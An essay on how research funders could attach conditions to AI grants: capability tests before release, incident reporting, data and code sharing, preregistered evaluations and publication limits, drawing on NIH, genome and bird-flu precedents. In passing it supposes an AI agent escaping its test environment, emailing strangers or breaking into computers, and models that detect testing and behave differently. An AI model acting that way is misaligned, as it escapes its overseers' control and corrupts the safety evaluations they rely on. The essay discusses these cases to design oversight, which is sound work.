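DNA screening can catch a dangerous design only when someone orders the DNA. Doni Bloomfield, Jaspreet Pannu and colleagues argued in *Science* in 2024 that governments should require developers to test advanced biological AI models before release. The requirement would cover only models trained with very large amounts of computing power or on especially sensitive data, such as data that link changes in a virus's genes to its ability to spread.

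They were asking mainly for legislation, but the proposal would also work as a grant condition. A funder knows from the application what data a team plans to use, and can ask for an evaluation before paying the last instalment. It wouldn't have to require one from the many teams whose models only predict things like how well a crop resists drought. As with other grant conditions, the main weakness is that it would bind only the teams the funder supports.

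In 2024, more than 100 scientists signed voluntary commitments on AI and protein design, including one to buy DNA only from suppliers that screen orders. A funder could make such a commitment a condition of its grants without much resistance, though this would change little for the scientists who had already signed.

### Accidents as well as results

A test threshold won't catch every problem. Somebody may leak a model, or an AI agent may get out of its test environment and send emails to strangers. A funder therefore also needs incident reports, which cover things that go wrong whether or not the researchers were testing for them.

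NIH has such a condition for genetic engineering. Institutions must report significant problems, violations, accidents and illnesses within 30 days. They must immediately report a clear exposure to the organism in a laboratory with moderate precautions, or even a possible exposure in the two most secure kinds of laboratory. According to NIH, anyone can request the reports under the Freedom of Information Act. NIH's draft biosafety policy would revise these rules.

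AI funders could use the same tiers. A grantee might have 30 days to report that an agent had deleted some of the project's own files, and one day to report that the agent had broken into someone else's computer. For a team working with especially dangerous models, the one-day rule could also cover suspected break-ins.

Publishing incident reports would help other laboratories avoid the same mistakes, but it could discourage people from reporting. A funder could publish a short summary without the team's name once the problem is fixed.

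### A sample clause

The following clause is for a hypothetical project that trains an AI agent to write and repair software. All the numbers are invented.

> 1. Before training begins, the recipient and the funder will agree on 100 private tasks that test whether a model can find and exploit security flaws in software without human help. The reference model named in Annex A must have failed every task.
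> 2. The recipient will run these tasks when training ends, again after any further training or addition of tools, and at least 30 days before giving anyone outside the project access to the model. The model gets ten attempts at each task, with the tools and computing budget in Annex A.
> 3. If the model completes 20 or more tasks, the recipient will stop training it and give nobody else access. The recipient may still run tests to confirm the result.
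> 4. The principal investigator will notify the funder's safety officer and the university's research office within 24 hours of seeing the result, and send them the full test records within seven days.
> 5. If the recipient is unsure whether the model has reached the threshold, it will act as though the model has.
> 6. The funder will decide within 14 days whether the work may continue, and on what terms. If the funder misses this deadline, the recipient may resume training but may not release the model.

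Annex A would specify the method of measurement, which EcoHealth's terms left open. Under the fifth item, a team that thinks its result doesn't count has to make that case to the funder. Under the sixth, a slow funder can't stop a project indefinitely, but the team can't treat the funder's silence as permission to release. A funder should not use this clause unless it has someone who can read the test records within two weeks.

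The expense is probably manageable. If each attempt costs $5, which is a guess, a test with ten attempts at each of 100 tasks would cost $5,000. Three tests would cost $15,000, or about 2% of an $800,000 grant. Writing 100 good private tasks would cost much more, so funders should share the tasks.

The clause specifies which models it covers by what they can do, partly because official terms for AI are so broad. Since October 2026, an executive order has required US agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence". NIH's *USG Policy for the use of Super Intelligence* (2026) defines the term to include machine-based systems that make predictions, recommendations or decisions for human-defined objectives. Requiring a safety test for every project that uses "Super Intelligence" could therefore mean testing a spam filter.

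### Why 20 tasks is a worse limit than tenfold growth

Virologists can compare a chimeric virus with its parent virus in the same kind of mouse, on the same day, using the same measurement. They can still disagree about which measurement counts, as EcoHealth's case shows, but they can settle that in advance. Several of the problems with an AI threshold would remain even if everyone agreed on the test.

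An AI score depends heavily on how hard the tester tries. Suppose a model has a 5% chance of completing a certain task on each attempt, and the attempts are independent. Its chance of completing the task at least once in *n* attempts is:

*1 − 0.95ⁿ*

That gives 5% for one attempt, 40% for ten and over 99% for 100. A team that allowed only one attempt might honestly report that the model is safe, even though it would be dangerous in the hands of a criminal who let it run overnight. Better instructions or tools can also raise the score, and someone may invent them a month after the test.

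Chance also affects whether a model reaches the threshold. A model that could complete 18% of all tasks like these would reach 20 on a random set of 100 about a third of the time, and one that could complete 22% would fall short a little over a quarter of the time. With 400 tasks and a threshold of 80, each error would happen about one time in six, but the test would cost four times as much. A funder could make these errors less likely by asking for a second set of tasks whenever a model completes between, say, 15 and 25 of the first 100 tasks.

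Unlike a virus, some models can also detect that they are being tested and behave differently. A tester can look for signs of this in the records, but a low score from such a model is weaker evidence than a low measurement from a virus test in mice.

The parent virus is a stable baseline, but the reference model in Annex A will soon be out of date. If a free public model can complete 40 of the tasks by the second year, stopping a university team at 20 protects nobody. The funder could update the reference model every few months, but then the team would start work without knowing what limit it will eventually face.

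In biology, the most convincing test may be too dangerous to run. To find out for certain whether a model can design a more contagious virus, someone would have to make the virus, and the July policy bans federal funding for that work. Testers have to use safer substitutes, such as harmless viruses or questions with known answers, and guess how well the results apply to dangerous viruses.

Computing power is much easier to measure. A common estimate of the number of operations needed to train a language model is:

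*operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens*

Parameters are the learned numbers in the model, and tokens are the pieces of data it trains on. Training a model with 7 billion parameters on 2.4 trillion tokens takes about 10²³ operations. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI set that level as the threshold at which companies had to report models trained mainly on biological sequences. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. A researcher can calculate the number of operations before training starts, and a funder can check it against the computing bill.

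Computing power, perhaps along with the kind of data used, is a reasonable way to decide which projects have to run a safety test. But computing power is a poor way to decide which projects have to stop, because a large model of plant genomes may be harmless and a small model trained on the wrong viral data may not be.

Before putting the stopping-point test in any grant, a funder could have two laboratories independently run the same model through the 100 tasks. If one gets 12 and the other gets 27, the test isn't yet reliable enough to decide when research must stop.

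## Requiring data, code and results to be shared

Safety tests and incident reports mainly inform the funder, while a sharing mandate also informs other researchers and the public. The funder has to decide what grantees must share, where and by when, which exceptions to accept, and who pays. Genome scientists and American biomedical funders have been working on these questions for three decades, and AI funders can copy much of what they did. The exceptions are the hardest part to copy because so much AI research depends on data and models that grantees don't own.

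### The Bermuda rule

In February 1996, about 50 scientists and officials met in Bermuda to plan the sequencing of the human genome. Biologists usually released their data when they published a paper. NIH and the US Department of Energy already wanted genome maps and early sequences released within six months, and the attendees agreed to release data much faster than that.

The agreement covered all human sequence from large centres with public-interest funding, according to the U.S. Department of Energy's *Policies on Release of Human Genomic Sequence Data*. The centres would put finished sequence in public databases immediately and release unfinished stretches as soon as possible. Some would automatically release unfinished stretches longer than 1,000 DNA letters every day. Guyer's *Statement on the Rapid Release of Genomic DNA Sequence* gives 24 hours as the suggested limit for releasing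 unfinished stretches. A second meeting in 1997 set a standard of at most one error in 10,000 letters for most of the sequence.

*The Bermuda Triangle* (Maxson Jones, Ankeny and Cook-Deegan, 2018) traces the daily release of DNA sequences to biologists who studied a nematode worm. Two of them, John Sulston and Robert Waterston, proposed it for the human genome. Daily release helped laboratories check the quality of each other's work and avoid sequencing the same stretch twice. It also made genes of unknown function harder to patent, because a public sequence was no longer new.

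Other scientists objected that the data would be full of mistakes. Maynard Olson, who boycotted the meeting, thought a laboratory needed more than 24 hours to find out whether its machine was running properly. Craig Venter and Mark Adams argued in *Science* against imposing nightly release on every laboratory. Sulston answered that the unfinished data were a "prerelease", which people could ignore. This seems a good answer as long as the label stays attached to the data.

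The funders had unusual power to insist on data sharing. NIH and the Wellcome Trust, a British medical charity, paid for 90% of the project's human sequencing, and a laboratory that held back its data risked losing its place in one of the most exciting projects in biology. One American official called the pressure on slow laboratories "punishment by public humiliation". Germany, France and Japan had to make exceptions to their own data policies to stay in the project.

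No AI funder has this kind of power over its field. Genome data were also much simpler than most AI data, because a sequence is a string written in just four letters, and three linked public databases already existed to store them. The closest match in AI might be a shared archive of AI agents' failures, if a few funders paid most of the laboratories that collected them and agreed on a format first.

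### NIH's rules for data and papers

NIH's data policy (NIH, 2020) took effect in January 2023 and covers all NIH-funded research that generates scientific data. The 2003 policy it replaced covered only large awards. Applicants submit a plan with their proposal, and NIH staff assess it. Outside reviewers may comment on the budget for sharing, but their comments don't affect the proposal's score. The approved plan becomes a term of the award.

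The policy defines scientific data as the recorded facts that other scientists would need to validate and replicate the findings, whether or not the researcher publishes them. This includes data from tests that found no effect, but not laboratory notebooks or preliminary analyses. Researchers must share the data by the time they publish or by the end of the award, whichever comes first. Without the second deadline, a researcher could keep disappointing data private by never publishing.

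NIH strongly encourages researchers to deposit data in an established repository rather than keep it themselves and share it on request. Grants can pay for preparing the data and for storing it, even for years after the project, but researchers have to spend the money before the award ends.

NIH requires researchers to have a data-sharing plan and comply with it, but it doesn't require everyone to share everything. It expects researchers to "maximize appropriate data sharing". Many people who commented on the draft policy wanted sharing to be the default, with exceptions only for good reasons, but NIH decided that research varied too much for a uniform rule. How much a researcher is obliged to share therefore depends on the plan that NIH accepts.

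NIH has since shortened the plans. After evaluating more than 1,100 of them, NIH (2026) found that most were acceptable but many were too long and unnecessarily detailed. Since 25 May 2026, applicants have answered mostly yes-or-no questions, with up to 300 words to justify any limits on sharing. This will save a lot of time, and a "yes" is easy to check against a repository. But according to UC Merced's *FAQ*, the earlier plans also described related tools, software and code. These matter for AI, and none of the seven items on the new form covers them.

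Under NIH's *Implementation Update* (2026), researchers also no longer need prior approval to modify an approved plan, and since 1 October they have reported changes in their regular progress reports. A team could promise to share everything, win the grant and then narrow the promise before anyone at NIH had looked at the change. NIH could still object when it read the report, but by then the team might already have signed an agreement with a partner.

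The rule for papers is firmer. According to NIH's *Public Access Policy Details*, researchers must deposit a manuscript in the free archive PubMed Central if a journal accepted it on or after 1 July 2025. The public can read it there from the day the journal publishes the final article, whereas the previous policy allowed a delay of up to 12 months.

NIH's *The National Institutes of Health Public Access Policy* (2024) explains how a funder can require papers to be shared when the journal wants to own them. Recipients give NIH the right to make the manuscript public when they accept the grant, before they submit the manuscript to any journal. Depositing the manuscript is free, and the grant can also pay reasonable journal fees until close-out. If researchers don't comply, NIH can delay the next instalment. Whether the policy applies depends on the date the journal accepted the paper, so it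 also covers papers from grants that ended years ago.

A firm rule is easier for papers than for data because every project produces much the same thing, a finished document. But an AI funder would need to check NIH's wording before copying it. NIH's policy applies to journals, which it defines as periodicals that meet criteria such as qualifying for a serial number and being intended to continue indefinitely. AI researchers publish much of their work at conferences. A long-running series of conference proceedings might qualify, but a paper that a team only posts online would not. A funder that wants to cover both kinds of paper should name conferences and preprints in the award terms.

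### What happened when heart trials had to register

Researchers can share every paper and dataset and still mislead readers by emphasising whichever result looks best. To prevent this, medical funders and journals require researchers to register a clinical trial and declare its main outcome in advance.

Kaplan and Irvin (2015), in *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased*, examined 55 large trials of drugs and dietary supplements for heart disease, all funded by the National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute, part of NIH. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 (57%) found a significant benefit on the main outcome, compared with only two of the 25 (8%) published from 2000 onwards.

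Researchers had registered all 25 later trials on the public site ClinicalTrials.gov before publication, but none of the earlier ones. Twelve of the 25 showed a significant benefit on some heart-related measure other than the main outcome. Without registration, the researchers could perhaps have presented that measure as the main outcome. Seven of the 30 earlier papers did not specify a main outcome.

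The drop fits the idea that registration stopped researchers from picking their best result, but doesn't prove it. All of the trials in the later period were registered and none in the earlier period were, so anything else that changed around 2000 could also explain the drop.

Kaplan and Irvin could rule out some alternative explanations. For example, the later trials didn't face tougher comparisons, since 64% of them tested the treatment against a placebo, compared with 60% of the earlier ones. But ordinary heart care had improved, which makes it harder for a new treatment to add anything. The institute was also directly involved in nearly 80% of the later trials, whereas scientists outside it had initiated most of the earlier ones. Kaplan and Irvin say their study can't show causation.

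Eighteen of the 25 registered trials had started before 2000, the year ClinicalTrials.gov opened, so the researchers must have registered them partway through. Some may have chosen a main outcome years earlier. In those cases, registration made it harder to switch outcomes later but didn't prompt the original choice.

A better test would compare registered and unregistered trials from the same years, or check the earlier trials' original protocols against what the researchers published. Registration probably contributed to the drop, but I wouldn't use the fall from 57% to 8% to predict the effect of registration in another field.

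### Registering an AI evaluation

AI researchers have even more opportunity to pick their best result, because they can run 20 tests in an afternoon. Suppose a new safety method does nothing, and each of 20 independent tests has a 5% chance of wrongly showing an improvement. The chance that at least one test shows an improvement is about 64%, and a team that reported only that test could publish the method as a success.

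The team would register an evaluation by filing a short, dated record before running it. The record would name the exact model version, the tasks, the number of attempts at each, the scoring method and the main outcome. It would also specify when the team may discard a run, such as after a server failure. The team could still explore anything else, but would have to label those results as exploratory. If the idea was commercially sensitive, the registry could keep the record private until the results came out.

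The obvious way for a team to cheat is to run the evaluation before registering it. This is difficult in a heart trial that takes years and involves hundreds of doctors, but easy when the evaluation runs on a rented computer. For the most important tests, a funder could prevent this by having an outside group hold the tasks and release them only after the team has registered. For ordinary tests, the funder would have to rely on computing logs or trust the team.

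The funder should also tie its final payment to a report on the registered outcome, whatever that outcome is. Otherwise a team with a null result has little reason to finish writing it up.

### What an AI mandate could cover

A mandate to share "data" leaves out much of what an AI project produces, and a file is often useless without the information needed to run or interpret it. The table lists the main things a funder could ask for.

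| Output | What other people need in order to use it |
|---|---|
| Training data | Sources, dates, licences and filtering steps, along with the files |
| Code | Software versions, settings and a small example that runs |
| Model weights | Code that loads the model, a licence and the hardware requirements |
| Evaluation prompts | Exact wording, scoring rules, model version and number of attempts |
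| Failed runs | What the team tried, what went wrong and why it stopped |
| Null safety results | The size of the test and the smallest effect it could have detected |

If evaluation prompts are made public, developers may train on them, even by accident, and a high score then means less. A funder could ask the research team to publish half of the prompts and deposit the rest with an outside tester.

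A sharing requirement needs a clear cut-off for which failed runs it covers. Under NIH's definition, a training run that crashed on the first day would probably count as a preliminary analysis, while one that finished but showed the method didn't work would probably count as data. Many runs fall in between. A funder could require one line in a public log for every run that used more than 1% of the project's computing budget, which would limit the log to at most 100 lines.

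Null safety results may be the most valuable item in the table. If a method for detecting deceptive models fails and the failure goes unreported, other laboratories may waste months on the method, or a company may rely on it. NIH's end-of-award deadline would suit these results, especially if the student who ran the experiment is about to leave for a job in industry.

Storage is usually cheap. The weights of a model with 7 billion parameters take up about 14 gigabytes at two bytes each, which fits on a memory stick. A training set of 2.4 trillion tokens, at roughly four bytes each, is about 10 terabytes. Storing it for five years would cost $12,000, assuming a price of roughly $20 per terabyte per month. Under a cost rule like NIH's, the team would have to pay for all five years before the grant ended. Writing good documentation could easily cost more, because it might take a skilled engineer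 a month.

### The AI Action Plan's proposal

The US government has proposed a sharing mandate specifically for AI. The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 recommends requiring federally funded researchers to disclose the "non-proprietary, non-sensitive datasets" that AI models use during their research, according to IAPP's *White House unveils AI Action Plan*. It also proposes that agencies reviewing a grant application consider the impact of datasets the applicant has already released, the physics organisation AIP reports. The plan doesn't bind agencies, the law firm Latham & Watkins points out.

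The second proposal may have more effect than the first. A researcher who has to disclose a dataset can do the minimum, but one whose next grant depends on other people using the dataset has a reason to make it easy to use. But reviewers may reward large, popular datasets over small ones that matter for safety, such as a careful record of 50 serious failures.

The disclosure proposal is vague. To "disclose" a dataset could mean naming it or publishing it. The datasets that a model "uses" could include its training data, its test data, and any files a user gave it. A biologist who used a commercial chatbot to sort images could list the images, but could not find out everything the developer had trained the chatbot on.

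NIH's new data form, which came out seven months after the plan, doesn't include the proposed disclosure. Applicants list the main types of data they expect to generate, but not the datasets their AI models will use. A team that trained a model on another group's public brain scans could complete the form without naming the dataset. NIH could ask for this elsewhere in an application, but adding one line to the form would be simpler.

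### When researchers can say no

The Action Plan exempts proprietary and sensitive data. NIH has a more detailed list of acceptable reasons for limiting sharing, which UC Merced reproduces. The list includes participants' consent and privacy, legal prohibitions, and restrictions in agreements with other organisations. NIH generally rejects some common reasons, such as that a dataset is too small or that few people will want it.

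Privacy can justify limiting access to data, but it rarely justifies sharing nothing. NIH accepts privacy as a reason to limit sharing when measures such as removing names would not protect participants well enough. Chatbot conversations are a hard case because people describe their illnesses, jobs and families in ways that could identify them even without a name. A repository could let approved researchers study these conversations under an agreement. A team that trained a model on them may also need to restrict access to the model's weights, since models can sometimes reproduce parts of their training data.

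Licensed data make sharing difficult for many AI projects. A university that has paid for access to a newspaper archive usually can't give copies away. But its researchers can publish a list of the articles they used and the code that turned them into a training set, so that anyone else with a licence can rebuild the set.

Researchers who study a company's model can often only send it prompts and receive answers, so they have no weights to share. They can share the prompts, all the answers, the settings, the date and the exact version of the model, unless the company's terms forbid it. Even then, nobody can repeat the experiment once the company withdraws that version. A funder could ask the team to run some of the same tests on a model with public weights, which would at least show whether the method works on another model.

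The risk of misuse is a separate reason to withhold material, because it depends on what strangers might do rather than on a duty to a participant or an owner. A set of prompts that reliably makes chatbots explain how to build weapons would help criminals as well as other safety teams. NIH's examples of acceptable reasons for limiting sharing don't include this risk, although a researcher could presumably raise it as an ethical limit. An AI mandate should name misuse as a reason and have someone outside the team decide when it applies, because researchers could otherwise withhold embarrassing results by calling them dangerous.

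### How an exception can swallow the rule

Each of these exceptions is reasonable, but together they could cover most AI research. In a hypothetical programme of 100 projects, 20 use private records, 40 use licensed data and 30 test company models, with no overlap. If an exception excuses the whole project, only ten projects have to share anything. But all 100 still have to share something, even if only code, prompts or a list of sources, if an exception covers just the files that the team can't release.

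Researchers can also create an exception for themselves. NIH accepts restrictions from "existing or anticipated agreements", including agreements with partners. This makes sense when a hospital will provide patient records only under a contract. But an AI team could invite a company to join its project, agree to keep the results confidential, and then cite that agreement as the reason it can't share them. FASEB's guidance on writing a plan also lists proprietary development as a possible limit, which a researcher who hopes to start a company could apply to nearly anything.

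A funder can close most of this gap by accepting only agreements that the team disclosed in its application and requiring permission for any new one that would restrict sharing. That would mean keeping the prior-approval requirement that NIH has just dropped, at least for such agreements.

If a team says its licence does not allow sharing, the funder should also ask for details. The team could quote the clause that forbids sharing, list the files it affects and give the date when the restriction ends. This would fit easily into the 300 words that NIH allows, and a programme officer could check it against the licence.

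## Restricting publication and model release

A sharing mandate can excuse a team from releasing something hazardous, whereas a disclosure limit forbids or delays the release. These limits range from requiring little more than an email to the funder to conditions that can bring a university's research under export-control law. A university facing the strictest conditions may prefer to turn down the grant.

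### From advance notice to a ban

Suppose a team has trained a model that finds security flaws in the software that runs water treatment plants. The table lists the limits a funder could have put in the grant, from least to most restrictive.

| Limit | What it protects | What it costs the researcher |
|---|---|---|
| Advance notice to the funder | The funder has time to warn the plants' operators | An email, and perhaps some pressure to soften the paper |
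| Comment period | A second reader may spot a hazard the team missed | A few weeks, plus the work of replying |
| Delay | Operators can repair the flaws first | A rival may publish first, or a student may miss a conference deadline |
| Redaction | Attackers don't get the most usable details | Other scientists can't repeat the work and may doubt it |
| Access for vetted users only | Defenders can use the model and strangers can't | Someone has to check applicants for years, and fewer people build on the work |
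| Approval before publication | The funder can stop a release that the team wrongly thinks is safe | The team can't promise a student that her work will ever appear |
| Ban | The result stays secret for as long as everyone obeys | The team gets almost no public credit for the work |

A comment period and an approval requirement can look similar in a grant agreement, but if the funder doesn't reply, the team can publish only under the comment period, once the time runs out. Approval can also take a lot of staff time. A foundation with 40 grants, each producing three papers a year, would have 120 papers to approve annually. At four hours each, that is 480 hours, or about a quarter of a full-time job, mostly spent on harmless papers. A funder that wants a right of approval should limit it to a short list of hazards and set a deadline for its own answer.

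Delay helps only if somebody uses the time to reduce the risk. Ninety days may be enough to repair a software flaw, but instructions for making a virus will be just as dangerous afterward.

A funder can also set different limits for a paper and a model. The team could publish its test scores immediately but keep the weights private. Giving only vetted outsiders access should be easier for a model than for a paper, because they can test a model on the team's server without receiving a copy, whereas anyone who reads a paper keeps what they have learned.

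### NIH's rule on models trained on human genomes

The most direct AI example is from NIH, which holds large collections of human genetic data and lets scientists use the data if they agree not to pass it on. *Protecting Human Genomic Data when Developing Generative Artificial Intelligence Tools and Applications*, issued by NIH on 28 March 2025, applies this agreement to generative models. NIH now treats a model trained on the data, including its parameters, as a derivative of the data.

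Scientists may still develop such models if NIH has approved that use. But they can share a model only with collaborators whom NIH has also approved to use the data, and they must not keep it after the project closes. They can ask to renew an expiring project to keep using the model. They also must not enter the data into public AI tools such as chatbots.

The rule is part of the agreement for using the data, so it isn't strictly a grant condition. It is unusually broad because it applies to anyone who uses the data, whoever pays for the research. Scientists can still publish papers about their models.

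A generative genome model typically learns to predict the next letter of DNA from the letters before it. If a stretch of DNA appears often in the training data, or the dataset is small, the model may memorize that stretch as well as learn the general pattern. Someone who enters the beginning of a person's sequence might then get the rest. An attacker who already has the person's DNA can run a simpler test by checking how well the model predicts it. If the model does unusually well, the person was probably in the training data, which would reveal a diagnosis if everyone in the data had the same disease.

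In *Quantifying Memorization and Privacy Risks in Genomic Language Models*, Nemecek, Li and colleagues (2026) tested for these leaks by planting artificial sequences in the training data, repeating some more than others, and then trying to detect or recover them. All four models they tested, the largest with 7 billion parameters, memorised some of their training data. None of that data came from patients, so the experiment shows that such models can leak training data, but not how much a model trained on NIH's data would reveal.

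Even a small leak of genetic data could be serious. Nemecek and colleagues point out that a few hundred variants are enough to identify most people. Nobody can replace a genome as they would a stolen password, and a leak also exposes relatives who never agreed to take part.

Universities passed the rule on quickly. WashU's *NIH Guidance on Genomic Data and Artificial Intelligence* (2025) went out to researchers within a week. NIH's *Request for Information on Responsibly Developing and Sharing Generative Artificial Intelligence Tools* (May 2025) described the rule as a temporary pause and asked for ideas on preventing leaks. NIH has since posted the replies but does not appear to have issued the guidance it promised, so the pause has lasted more than 20 months.

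The duty to delete models is probably the part that harms science most. Once a team has deleted its model, anyone who doubts the published results has to get access to the data and train a new one. In March 2026 the medical informatics society AMIA (2026), commenting on a broader draft policy from NIH (2025), urged NIH to explicitly support reproducible AI development where access to data is controlled. The draft would require controlled access for 11 kinds of human data, including health records and facial images. Its requirements do not mention generative models, but if NIH extended its genomic rule to all 11 kinds, the restrictions would cover a large share of medical AI.

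Some research teams already restrict their models in similar ways. *HELICS* (2026), which presents a method for generating synthetic genomes, came out with summary statistics but without the trained models, possibly for reasons other than NIH's rule. *Scaling Electronic Health Record Foundation Models for Population Health Management* (2025) shares its model weights only with researchers who hold the same licence for the underlying health records.

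*OpenMHC* (2026) has a lighter rule for its health data from wearable devices. Users may train generative models on the data as long as nobody can obtain or recreate the data from the models. This rule targets the actual harm, but to meet it researchers would have to prove that no attack will ever work. Nemecek and colleagues found that different models leaked training data under different tests, so passing one test is weak evidence of safety.

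NIH could drop the deletion rule without much more risk by keeping finished models in a secure archive, open only to scientists approved to use the same data. These scientists can already see the genomes, so they would learn little from the model that they couldn't look up. The remaining risk is that one of them passes the model on. *Biomedical data repositories require governance for artificial intelligence/machine learning applications* questions whether anyone can enforce agreements that forbid this, and argues that temporarily suspending an offender's access is unlikely to deter misuse. The same doubt applies to NIH's current rule, since a scientist can secretly keep a copy of a model she was supposed to delete.

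### The bird-flu papers

In 2011 two teams found mutations that let H5N1 bird flu spread through the air between ferrets, which flu researchers use as stand-ins for people. Ron Fouchier's team at Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam sent its paper to *Science*, and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's team at the University of Wisconsin sent theirs to *Nature*. The National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), which advises the US government, reviewed both papers. In December it recommended that the journals leave out the details that would let someone repeat the work.

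Both authors agreed to submit redacted versions, but health officials and flu scientists might need the missing details, and nobody could devise a way to share them only with those groups. Redaction also triggered American and Dutch export controls, because the redacted papers no longer counted as full sharing of the data, according to CIDRAP's *Export controls still blocking publication of Fouchier's H5N1 study*.

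The authors presented more data at a World Health Organization meeting in February 2012 and revised their papers. At the end of March the board reversed its advice. It unanimously supported publishing Kawaoka's revised paper in full and voted 12 to 6 for publishing Fouchier's data, methods and conclusions after some scientific clarifications (NSABB, *Findings and Recommendations*, 2012). The majority thought that the revised papers did not show how to make a virus that was both highly lethal and airborne, and that knowing the mutations could help health officials watch for them in nature.

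The six dissenters thought Fouchier's paper would enable misuse in the near term. They also doubted the benefit, because flu surveillance was too slow to catch a highly transmissible virus before it spread. CIDRAP reported that Michael Imperiale, a board member, called the lack of any way to share the studies selectively a major factor in the reversal. The board had wanted to restrict a few details but had to choose between publishing them and withholding them from everyone.

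The Dutch government still required Fouchier to get an export licence. He threatened to submit the paper without one, then applied under protest and received the licence on 27 April, according to PoultryMed's *Dutch government approve publication of H5N1 study* (2012). Kawaoka's paper came out in May and Fouchier's followed, according to Nature's *Freeze on mutant flu research set to thaw*. A Dutch court later sided with the government on the licence, but an appeal court annulled that ruling in 2015, as The Trench's *Understanding the Dutch export licence requirement for publishing life science research* recounts.

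The board saw the manuscripts only after the viruses had been made and the papers submitted to two journals, too late to influence the experiments. It found that both laboratories had worked under rigorous biosafety conditions, but those conditions were meant to contain the virus and did not settle who should see the results. The board concluded that researchers and funders should identify such problems early, rather than when a manuscript is ready.

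In a review before the work began, a funder could have discussed the choice of virus with Fouchier's team. Even the six dissenters were less worried about Kawaoka's paper, because his team had used less virulent strains. A similar design might have made Fouchier's results less informative, but it might also have avoided much of the argument over publishing them.

The equivalent in AI is to discuss the training data first. A team that trains a biological model without data on dangerous human viruses may have nothing to redact later. If the project needs those data, the funder and the team can agree before training who will decide on release, who may test the model and how long a decision can take. Setting up the server for outside testers at that point would also be sensible, since the bird-flu board found that it could not create a system for controlled access in a few months.

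### Why a university may refuse the money

In the 1980s, American officials worried that the Soviet bloc was acquiring military technology from the United States. A National Academy of Sciences study concluded in 1982 that universities and open publication were only a minor source of the losses. The Reagan administration then issued a directive, NSDD-189, *National Policy on the Transfer of Scientific, Technical and Engineering Information* (1985). It covers federally funded "fundamental research", meaning basic and applied research whose results scientists ordinarily publish.

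Under the directive, the products of such research should remain unrestricted "to the maximum extent possible". If national security requires control, the agency must classify the work, and it must decide whether to do so before making the award. It may not restrict how researchers conduct or report unclassified fundamental research, except as a statute provides. The government has reaffirmed the directive several times, including shortly after the attacks of 11 September 2001, according to the National Academies. It was still current in March 2026, according to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Fundamental Research, National Security, and the Quiet Shift Facing Universities* (2026).

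A federal agency that wants AI researchers to keep a result partly secret therefore has few options between leaving it open and classifying it. The directive doesn't bind private foundations, but a foundation's terms can still cause problems for a university under export law.

American export controls also apply inside the country. If a professor shows controlled technology to a foreign student, the law can treat this as an export to the student's home country, and the university may need a licence. The law excludes technology that comes from fundamental research and that the researchers intend to publish. Mayer Brown explains that this exclusion applies only if the researchers have not accepted restrictions for proprietary or national security reasons.

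Suppose a foundation offers a university $300,000 to build a model of viral proteins, but wants to approve every paper in case the results could help someone make a weapon. If the university signs, the project may lose the exclusion. The university then has to work out whether any of the technology is controlled and whether each foreign team member needs a licence, which depends on the technology, the person's nationality and institution, and what the person will do with it. Often no licence will be needed, but the university has to do this work for one modest grant and might still have to keep a student off the project.

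Stony Brook University warns its researchers that accepting prepublication review, or a sponsor's approval of publications, may void the exclusion. The warning covers any sponsor and both written and verbal agreements. A professor who verbally agrees to let a foundation approve her papers could therefore void the exclusion without the university knowing.

The reason for a limit may also matter. The definition that Mayer Brown quotes mentions proprietary and national security restrictions, so a limit that only protects patients' privacy is arguably safer. A funder should state its reason in the award terms and ask the university's export office about the wording before making an offer.

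Steve Eisner, Stanford's director of export compliance, said in Axios' *Trump administration's proposed export controls could hinder tech research* (2018) that Stanford, Harvard, MIT and other top institutions "do not take export controlled work by policy", so that students of any nationality can take part. He was talking about export-controlled work in general, and a publication clause does not automatically make a project controlled. But a university with such a policy has a strong reason to strike out the clause or decline the grant.

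Telling a university about the clause only after it has won the competition wastes everyone's time. Similarly, COGR argued in 2001 that universities with rules against secret research could avoid a restricted project if the federal agency told them about the restriction before the award. Early notice would be fairer, but the funder might then give the project to a company or a defence contractor, where fewer students would learn from it and outsiders would see less of the results.

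Mayer Brown expects more federal awards to require security plans, personnel disclosures and monitoring. Most of the recent measures it describes concern researchers' foreign partners and funding rather than what they publish. But a university that already has to check every collaborator will probably be less willing to accept a clause restricting publication.

### Publication clauses in AI grants

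AI funders' public documents contain few restrictions on publishing. AISI's Challenge Fund page lists no requirement for advance notice, approval or confidentiality, and DSIT's standard agreement for the Alignment Project has no specific limit on release. The AI Safety Fund's announcement does not include the fund's terms.

The signed agreements may still contain restrictions. Applicants should ask to see the terms before they spend weeks on a proposal, especially if a company is paying or providing access to its model.

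Confidentiality clauses can work as publication bans, so they need particular care. A company may reasonably want to protect the design of an unreleased model that it lends to a university team. But if the agreement defines confidential information as everything the team learns from the model, the clause also covers the team's own test results. A team that discovers the model helps people plan cyberattacks would then need the company's permission to publish that finding.

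A better clause would cover only information that the company supplies and marks as confidential, and expressly exclude the team's findings. The team could give the company 30 days' notice of a serious flaw and then publish. If the company thought publication would still be dangerous, an outside reviewer could decide. The funder should not make that decision when its donors sell the product.

### Dangerous capabilities and outside scrutiny

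The bird-flu board favoured open communication unless someone could directly misuse the information to create a significant, near-term risk to public health and safety, or the information was so dangerous that no benefit could justify the risk. Its members then disagreed about whether Fouchier's paper met that standard, so an AI funder shouldn't expect similar wording in its award terms to settle hard cases. Such wording is still better than "sensitive", which could cover almost anything.

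One reason to restrict the release of dangerous AI capabilities is that a release is permanent. If a team publishes the weights of a model that can design a more contagious virus, it can't retrieve them from everyone who has made a copy, whereas a team that wrongly keeps a harmless model private can still release it later. Waiting makes sense when the possible harm is very large and the evidence could soon improve, but it makes less sense for a flaw that criminals are already exploiting, because defenders need the information immediately.

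The argument against withholding models is that outsiders can't check them. *GENEB* (2026), which compares genomic models, had to leave out Gene42 and NTv3 because their developers had not released the weights, so it could not confirm the strong results reported for both. *Transformer models in genomics* argues that developers should release genomic models openly before anyone uses them in medicine, because independent groups can't otherwise audit them. Openness also helps research on privacy leaks. *Training-Data Extraction from Genomic Language Models* (Mao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) could confirm that a genomic model had reproduced long stretches of non-human training data because the model's developers had published both the model and the data.

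But putting files online does not guarantee scrutiny. *GENEB* also excluded one model because its released weights appeared to be corrupted, others because their code would not run properly, and Evo 2 because it needed expensive specialised chips. A funder that gives 20 qualified testers access to a working model on a server might get more useful criticism than one that requires a public release and never checks whether the files work.

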